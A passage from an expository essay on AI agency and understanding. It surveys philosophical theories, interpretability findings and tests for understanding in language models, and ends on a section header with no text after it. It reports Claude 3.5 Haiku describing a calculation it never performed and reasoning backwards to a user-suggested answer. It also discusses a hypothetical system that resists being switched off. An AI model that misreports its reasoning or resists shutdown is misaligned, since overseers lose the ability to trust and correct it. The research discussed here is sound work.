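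| Wide dispositionalism | Tendencies to have certain conscious experiences as well | Borderline at most, if they aren't conscious |
| Psychofunctionalism | States that work as they do in human psychology | Perhaps not |

The number of theories on which the answer is yes doesn't tell us which theory is true. The representationalist test is also rather easy to pass, because the residents' files contain English sentences, which mean something to any English speaker. A diary may contain the sentence "I want to hold a party" and influence what its owner does, but the diary doesn't want a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the believer is the whole system, including the model that reads the file.

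If a programmer changed the note so that the resident wanted to prevent the party, the resident would presumably work just as hard to prevent it. Barandiaran and Almendros could take this as proof that the goal was never the resident's own. But under the theories in the table, whether something counts as a desire doesn't depend on where it came from, so a system could have desires according to most of them and still fail the test for autonomous agency.

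### Agency without intelligence

Very simple agents need hardly any intelligence. *Agency in Humans and AI*, which the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton updated in July 2026, gives the example of a sponge larva. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle.

Dung thinks that more demanding kinds of agency, such as planning and acting for reasons, require a fair amount of intelligence. Anyone who defines agency as acting for reasons will probably find "agency without intelligence" contradictory, because acting for a reason seems to require some grasp of it.

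Floridi's thesis is most interesting for systems between these extremes, such as the one that booked the choir's trip. It kept to a budget, recognised that a nine-passenger limit mattered and changed its plan. If it could do the same with other trips and other obstacles, it would have functional understanding. Floridi could then call it an agent without intelligence only if intelligence requires more, such as grasping what a hotel is.

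Chai and Railton give a reason to expect agency and intelligence to develop together. An agent acts on an expectation, and the result may contradict it, so every action also tests the expectation behind it. Animals that could learn from wrong expectations could solve more problems, and agency and intelligence evolved together. The program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and it improved as its developers removed human guidance.

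This is a good account of how intelligence can arise, but it doesn't follow that an intelligent system has to keep acting. People could use a trained AlphaZero only to evaluate positions they give it. Chai and Railton themselves mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and isn't usually considered an agent. AlphaFold's abilities are narrow, though, so it doesn't show that a system could have broad intelligence without agency.

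### Intelligence without agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building Scientist AI, a system with that combination. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train it to explain the world rather than to imitate people, please them or achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues hope it could speed up research and check the plans of AI agents, blocking any action too likely to cause harm.

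Such a system could help design experiments without carrying any out. In an invented example, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two theories of a disease. Drug X has a 0.9 chance of working if theory A is true and a 0.1 chance if theory B is true. For drug Y, the chances are 0.6 and 0.5. If a trial shows that X works, the probability of theory A rises to 0.9. If a trial shows that Y works, it rises only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. The system can calculate from these predictions that X is the more informative drug to test, and people can decide whether to test it.

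Wong's account suggests an objection. Thinking a problem through is something people do, and philosophers call this mental agency. Even if simple agents can act without reasoning, it doesn't follow that a system could reason without being an agent. Chai and Railton similarly describe inquiry as a form of agency.

Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Bengio and colleagues say that agents act in their environment to achieve goals. They say agency comes in degrees, depending on a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness and the range of actions open to it. On their account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is almost completely paralysed, can take no such actions, however intelligent she is. Wong could reply that she is still an agent because she can think.

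Limiting a system to answering questions wouldn't make it safe if it had goals, because it could choose answers that led readers to act in ways that served those goals. Even an honest forecast of an election might change the result. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. They also propose a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects on the real world. These are proposals in a research plan, so they don't yet show that a very capable system would remain without goals.

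Bengio and colleagues also admit that somebody could turn their system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal, doing it, reporting what happened and asking again. A program could do the same, much as the program around the choir's model prompts it for each step. If a short loop is enough to turn a good predictor into an agent, agency in Floridi's thin sense is easy to add to a capable system and just as easy to remove.

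### What remains when the words are fixed

Much of the dispute is about what to call systems whose behaviour everyone agrees on. Floridi and those who disagree with him could all accept that the booking system worked through the night, pursued a goal the secretary had given it and did nothing to maintain itself. Floridi would call it an agent, Barandiaran and Almendros an automaton, and Figà-Talamanca a scaffold. The choice of name wouldn't help the secretary predict whether the system will book a hotel with a lift, but it might affect whom she blames if it doesn't.

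Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words. If having a belief requires an internal representation, researchers can look for one in the network as well as in its notes. Once we define "understanding", whether a system can handle long and unfamiliar tasks without understanding them is also partly a factual question.

Whether a system's goals always come from its user is also a factual question. Bengio and colleagues worry that training could produce goals that nobody intended. They are particularly concerned about self-preservation, because a system can't achieve its other goals if someone switches it off. If the booking system resisted being switched off so that it could finish buying the tickets, the secretary would need to know how to stop it, even if philosophers still disagreed about whether it was an agent.

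## What researchers have found inside the models

Floridi's first premise is that language models work on the form of texts and not on their meaning. This is a claim about what happens inside the models, so researchers can partly check it. In interpretability research, they can record every number in a network while it processes a sentence, change some of the numbers and see how the output changes.

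Keller and Eisenmann use a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr to explain why the check is necessary. Marr thought that to fully understand an information-processing system, we need to know what problem it solves, what procedure it uses and what hardware runs the procedure. The developers of a language model know the hardware, and they chose the problem, which is to predict the next token. But the procedure for any particular task depends on billions of parameters that the training algorithm set, and nobody can work out the procedure just by reading them.

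Many philosophers think that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from this idea and distinguish three kinds of understanding that a model might have:

- **Conceptual understanding:** The model connects different descriptions of the same thing through a single internal representation.
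- **State-of-the-world understanding:** The model connects these representations into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and may keep track of facts that change.
- **Principled understanding:** The model finds a rule that connects many facts, and uses the rule instead of memorising them.

### One representation for many descriptions

A text can refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in Japanese, and these descriptions may not share a single word. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic searched inside one of the company's models, Claude 3 Sonnet, for something the descriptions have in common.

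Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually helps to represent many unrelated things. Researchers look instead for features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers its neurons produce). A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if the directions overlap slightly and only a few features are active at once. To separate the features, the Anthropic researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the layer's activations from a very long list of features, with a penalty for using many at a time.

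One of the features became active whenever a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and also when the model received a picture of it. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it only weakly, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. The researchers then fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it has none, but this time it wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

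Beckmann and Queloz give this last experiment a lot of weight because it shows that the rest of the model uses the feature. But ten times the feature's maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature contributes to an ordinary answer. They also mention doubts about sparse autoencoders, which can miss a model's real features or pick up statistical accidents. One study they cite found that the technique can produce interpretable features even from a network with random parameters.

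In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, and separate features tracked the language. The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt, although the change only worked at about four times the normal strength.

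This finding is hard to explain if a model only tracks which words occur together, because French and Chinese sentences rarely share words. It fits conceptual role theory, since smallness relates to largeness in much the same way in every language. It doesn't show that the features are connected to actual small things.

### Dallas, Texas and a rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues also investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by recalling a stored sentence or by first identifying the state as Texas. They built a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features influenced which. They then tested the resulting hypothesis by changing activations in the original model.

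In the trace, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with features for California, which they had found by asking about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

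A stored sentence about Dallas couldn't produce that last answer, so the model used Texas as an intermediate step. But the trace also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which the model used at the same time.

The researchers also asked for a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also influenced the earlier word "like", which introduces the comparison. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

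In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan its rhymes, or their method missed some plans.

### The board inside an Othello network

Unlike the facts about Dallas, the state of a board game changes with every move. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

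Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the GPT-2 type only on such lists ("E3", "D3", "C5" and so on). It received no rules and no picture of a board, but it learned to predict legal moves. It could do this even in games that began with C5, though the researchers had removed all such games, a quarter of those possible, from its training data.

To find out whether the network represented the board, they used probes. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results and a constant:

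score = w · x + b

A positive score means the fact holds, and a negative one means it doesn't. Linear probes were bad at telling whether a square was black or white, but more complex probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%. A sceptic could still object that the complex probe, not the model, might be computing the state of the board.

A second group, led by Neel Nanda, trained linear probes to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent, rather than black discs from white as the first group had done. These probes could read the whole board almost perfectly. It makes sense for the network to store the board this way, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

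A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, both groups altered the internal board, for example by changing the colour of a disc. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard found similar boards inside larger, newer language models. These results are good evidence of state-of-the-world understanding as Beckmann and Queloz define it, at least for a very small world.

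The same network also depends on many special-purpose rules. Other researchers found one that updates certain squares only when a player has just moved to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. They also found neurons that track how far the game has progressed. When few moves are left, the network seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board and more on such rules.

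Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether networks trained on Othello use the board for tasks other than the one they were trained on. They invented tasks in which the right output depended only on the board, and gave each network a little training on them. A network that relies on the board should give the same output for two games that reach the same position, and usually different outputs for different positions.

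| Transformer network | Same output for the same board | Different outputs for different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |

A perfect score is 1. Training to predict Othello moves did not make the network better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. It tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained another type of network to output the board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the correct set of legal moves.

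These results don't contradict the experiments in which researchers altered the board. Someone can find their way to work every day and still draw a very poor map of the town. Similarly, the networks had learned as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

### Addition on a circle

The clearest example of a network that learned a principle comes from a much simpler task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. For example, 55 plus 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13.

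There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right and most of the others wrong, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. But the researchers kept training it on the same pairs, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

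The researchers then worked out the procedure from the network's parameters. The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This adds the two angles. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

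cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when c is the right answer. The network never has to subtract 113, because 126 steps around the circle end at the same point as 13 steps.

One circle isn't enough in practice. With k = 1, the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998, and a small error could reverse them. The network therefore uses five values of k and adds up the scores:

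| k | Score of 13 | Score of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 |

The table counts the five circles equally, while the network gives some more weight. Only the right answer gets the maximum score on all five.

Several tests support this account. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the scores the network gives to possible answers. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network had been gradually building this procedure well before its accuracy jumped. The jump came when a penalty on large parameters had cleared away the memorised answers, and it didn't happen without such a penalty.

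The network started with a table of answers and ended with a method that works for every pair, so it has principled understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's sense. But it receives each number as an arbitrary label, and it can use the method without any information that the labels stand for numbers. Floridi could say that it has found only a pattern in the form, as the network in Andreas's encyclopedia experiment did.

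The network is also tiny and does only one thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changes to the training settings led networks to learn quite different mechanisms for the same task.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Ordinary language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and their methods are messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four open models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer without writing any intermediate steps.

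In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers could match 91% of these important neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. When the right answer is 158, for example, each relevant neuron makes it only slightly more likely, but together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

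To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. On problems that fitted the pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model could still solve many of these problems because other rules also applied to them. A lack of rules didn't explain the model's mistakes. It had slightly more relevant neurons for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, but they did less to promote the correct number.

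Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise the answers nor follow a robust algorithm. They admit that people chose which patterns to look for. The models they studied also treated a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit as children do.

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar mixture to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

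Combining the estimate with the last digit can give an exact answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, only one of them is that close to the estimate. Whether we call this a bag of rules or an algorithm depends mainly on how reliable the estimate is.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, in a table of astronomical measurements, at the point where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. A rule stored only for prompts like "36+59=" would not have been active there.

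Researchers still disagree about whether language models use rules of thumb or more structured methods. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists studies that found each, and considers the question open. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) favours rules of thumb for comparing quantities, but adds that a model may use them alongside exact computation.

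Beckmann and Queloz think such mixtures are typical. They call a language model a "motley mix of mechanisms", in which good and bad methods work in parallel with little central control. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly checks whether one statement follows from two others. But if the statements are implausible, such as "all apples are vegetations", other mechanisms that respond to the content can override the circuit.

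Another study suggests that memory and reasoning are partly separate. Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

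In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the laws Newton used to explain them. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

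The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy for a network that already relied on Newton's law, but the predictions were poor. They used software to search for the formula that best described the predicted forces, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. For one sample it was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same software recovered Newton's law.

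This is strong evidence that a system can predict extremely well without having the underlying principle, but it doesn't show that such networks can't learn the principle. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were next to each other. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it couldn't work out distances.

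Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors. With these changes, a network that received the last 100 positions learned to fit ellipses. A probe could recover the size and shape of the ellipse from the network's activations with an R² of about 0.998, but could recover the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

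When they let the network use only the last two positions, the result was reversed, and the probe could read the force with an R² of about 0.999. There is a simple reason why two positions might have this effect. If the time step Δt is short, the next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Two points aren't enough to fit an ellipse, so the network needs the acceleration, which by Newton's laws is the force divided by the planet's mass.

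Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary for real understanding but not sufficient. Their results show an even weaker link between the two, because the network that fitted ellipses predicted the orbits more accurately than the one that represented Newtonian forces. They speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training. They also simplified the problem by using the same sun in every system, so their network didn't have to learn how the force depends on the sun's mass.

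It would also be unfair to say the network with the ellipses understood nothing, since Kepler understood a good deal about orbits without knowing why they were ellipses.

### Explanations that don't match the computation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the trace of its internal computation showed that it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit, with no sign of carrying.

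The way the model learned each skill makes the mismatch less strange. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the addition. Nothing in this training would make the model's explanation describe its own computation.

In a more worrying case, the researchers gave the model a problem that ended with multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't easily calculate that cosine. It wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. They then told it that someone had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4, and it worked backwards from 4 to give the cosine as 0.8. When they suggested other answers, it produced working that led to those instead. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, it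 got 8 whatever answer they suggested, and its written steps matched the computation the researchers traced.

A correct explanation is therefore poor evidence of how a model reached an answer. The model may describe the addition method taught in school but use a different one. An inaccurate explanation also doesn't show that the model can't add, just as a cyclist can be wrong about how she keeps her balance and still be able to ride.

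The model has some internal information about which questions it can answer. Features that lead it to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but replies that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it wrote that Batkin plays chess.

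### Why the findings need a theory of understanding

Experiments like these can show that a model represents something and that its output depends on the representation, but not that this amounts to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz say so, and their conclusion depends on the theory that understanding consists in grasping connections. A functionalist can accept it fairly easily. Searle would regard the bridge feature as another entry in the rule book, and someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience would find none of the traces relevant.

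What the features represent is also disputed. According to one theory that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, a state represents whatever it has the function of representing, and a history of selection can give it that function. Training kept the bridge feature because it helped the model with texts about the Golden Gate Bridge. Its function is therefore to represent the bridge, and Claude misapplied the concept when it described itself as the bridge. But a critic could reply that training selected the feature only for predicting texts, so perhaps its function is to represent talk about the bridge. Experiments on the activations seem unable to settle this, because both accounts predict the same activations.

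Floridi's premise is true if it means only that models receive and produce tokens and learn from statistical regularities among them, but that leaves open what they build from those regularities. If it means that nothing inside a model corresponds to what a text is about, the Othello board and the step through Texas are counterexamples. Floridi could keep the weaker version and argue that such internal structures still aren't a grasp of meaning. His case would then rest on his second premise, that a system which works only on form cannot understand, and he would need to explain what a grasp of meaning adds to these structures.

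Beckmann and Queloz also think we can trust someone's judgment in new cases if a few principles lie behind most of that person's answers. They add that with a language model, we usually can't tell whether an answer came from a principle or a collection of shortcuts, even if the model has been right many times before.

Looking inside a model doesn't yet solve this problem for most answers. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. In 2025 Anthropic said understanding the traces took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of a few dozen words, and a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers.

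## Tests meant to tell understanding from imitation

Tracing a model's computation takes hours even for a short prompt, so most researchers who want to know what a model understands give it a test. They may change the surface details of a question and see whether the model still answers correctly, to check that it hasn't just memorised the answer. They may also ask it to apply a concept it has just explained, because someone who can explain what a haiku is should be able to recognise one.

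Such tests can mislead in both directions, because a model may pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with understanding.

### A horse that answered arithmetic questions

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. People suspected his trainer of cheating, but Hans also got the answers right when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Questioners were unknowingly changing their expression when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping when he saw the change. Pfungst couldn't hide the signal even when he tried.

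More sums of the usual kind would not have shown that Hans was reading faces, because he would have got those right too. Pfungst needed a test on which a horse that could add and a horse that could read faces would give different answers.

Researchers have found similar behavior in AI systems. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer them when researchers left out the diagrams, because the wording of the questions was associated with the right answers.

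### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. She proposes six principles, which she illustrates in her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*:

1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to be smiling is actually terrified.
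2. Be sceptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments to test other explanations.
3. Invent new variations of the test questions, to find out whether the ability extends to them.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it is able to do. Young babies don't search for a toy under a cloth, but this may be because they can't coordinate the search, rather than because they think the toy has stopped existing.
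6. Analyse the mistakes, and publish negative results. GPT-4, for example, made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text than on an equivalent task with a likelier answer.

The second principle can take years to apply. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only after being helped. When they made it bounce in the other scene instead, the babies' preference changed. The first group defended its result with new experiments, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell says such exchanges are rare in AI, where conference reviewers tend to dismiss replications as lacking novelty.

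Her own group applied the fourth principle to a set of 480 simple puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) also asked solvers to state the rule in words. OpenAI's o3 model, which received the grids as numbers, got 76% of the answers right, and people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on a pattern the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% of people's.

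One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid. People saw colours instead of numbers, so they couldn't have come up with it.

When the models received pictures, by contrast, the scores understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 stated that rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Models often misjudged the size of the grid, which has nothing to do with grasping the rule.

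### Potemkin understanding

An exam has only a few questions, but we take a good mark as evidence that a student understands the subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a question or two will expose it.

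They call a minimal set of questions a keystone set if nobody who misunderstands the concept could get all of them right. Formally, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. If H contains all the interpretations that people might have, then S is a keystone set when, for every f in H:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

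The inference works for a language model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are also in H. A model that gets every keystone question right but is wrong about the concept elsewhere has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a verse in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme.

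Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples (such as whether two words form a slant rhyme), generate examples (such as a game in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy) and edit examples (such as a haiku with a missing section to complete).

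| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because the researchers adjusted the classification results for guessing:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

On a yes-or-no task, 80% accuracy gives a rate of 0.4, and tossing a coin gives a rate of 1. The rate can be read as the share of questions a model guessed, though some critics think the formula just makes the numbers look bigger. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, and the formula gives 1 − k, the share it guessed. Under this assumption, a model with 80% accuracy knew 60% of the answers and guessed 40%.

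The critics are right that the presentation is confusing. A reader who reads 0.55 as the share of wrong answers will think mistakes were twice as common as they were. Classifying also looks like the hardest task, although it produced the fewest wrong answers.

A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. Plenty of students can recite a definition and then fail to apply it, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in humans. Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this. When they required some correct classifications as well as a definition before crediting a model with the concept, its later answers improved only modestly. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether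 such a post shows the sunk cost fallacy.

Another of their experiments largely avoids these objections. They asked a model for an example of a concept, or for something that wasn't an example, and then asked it in a separate query whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 about 2%, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, so a model can give consistent answers about a concept and still apply it badly.

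### Stating a rule and using it in 2026

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the potemkin test to ARC, the collection of grid puzzles on which ConceptARC is modelled. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

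The models solved 63% to 89% of 400 public puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tasks on 21% to 58% of them. On 50 puzzles that the researchers wrote, the models passed all five on 1% to 8%.

These numbers are low partly because the standard is demanding. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers also used low reasoning settings for most models and had no formal human results for comparison. They kept a new puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it produced the right grid, but this doesn't measure how many of the five extra tasks people would pass.

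Beger and colleagues also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a wrong answer has to disagree with a program that is right. The 21% presumably comes from programs that passed the researchers' checks but were wrong in other cases. A more informative figure would be how often a model that had written a correct program failed the other tasks.

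Two other studies found similar gaps. In one, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 stated the rules correctly in all five trials, but in two it lost or distorted a rule when rewriting them for use. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble at other stages, and the three models together passed only 6 of 15 trials, a very small sample.

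*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested smaller open models on stories about what people know. A model might recognise that a shopper can't see the mould inside a sealed packet and still predict that she will put the packet back. A Llama model identified mental states correctly 99.4% of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions about behaviour and judgment. Changing the prompts closed part of the gap, so at least some of the failures were of performance rather than competence.

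### School mathematics with an extra clause

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 questions from a popular collection of school mathematics problems and turned them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways, producing 5,000 questions that needed the same steps as the originals. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, perhaps because the originals had been in their training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o, though, the overall drop was negligible.

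Adding a clause that didn't affect the answer had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy by up to 65%. In an example described by CircleID, models had to work out how many kiwis someone picked over three days. The question included the detail that some of the last day's kiwis were small, and models from OpenAI and Meta subtracted those. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

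In March 2026 researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had to produce their own extra clauses because Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its set. With all the new clauses, accuracy fell by an amount similar to the original drop. But when they had another AI model check the clauses, it judged only 117 of 945 to be truly irrelevant. One rejected clause gave a different weight for the same bags in an earlier season. On the 117 remaining questions, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

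GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also did well on the checked questions, so newer models don't fully explain the better result. The original test may have partly measured how a model interprets a confusing question. But a strict check might keep only the clauses that are easiest to ignore. The kiwi question doesn't seem very confusing, and a model that subtracts the small kiwis has made a mistake.

### Altered alphabets

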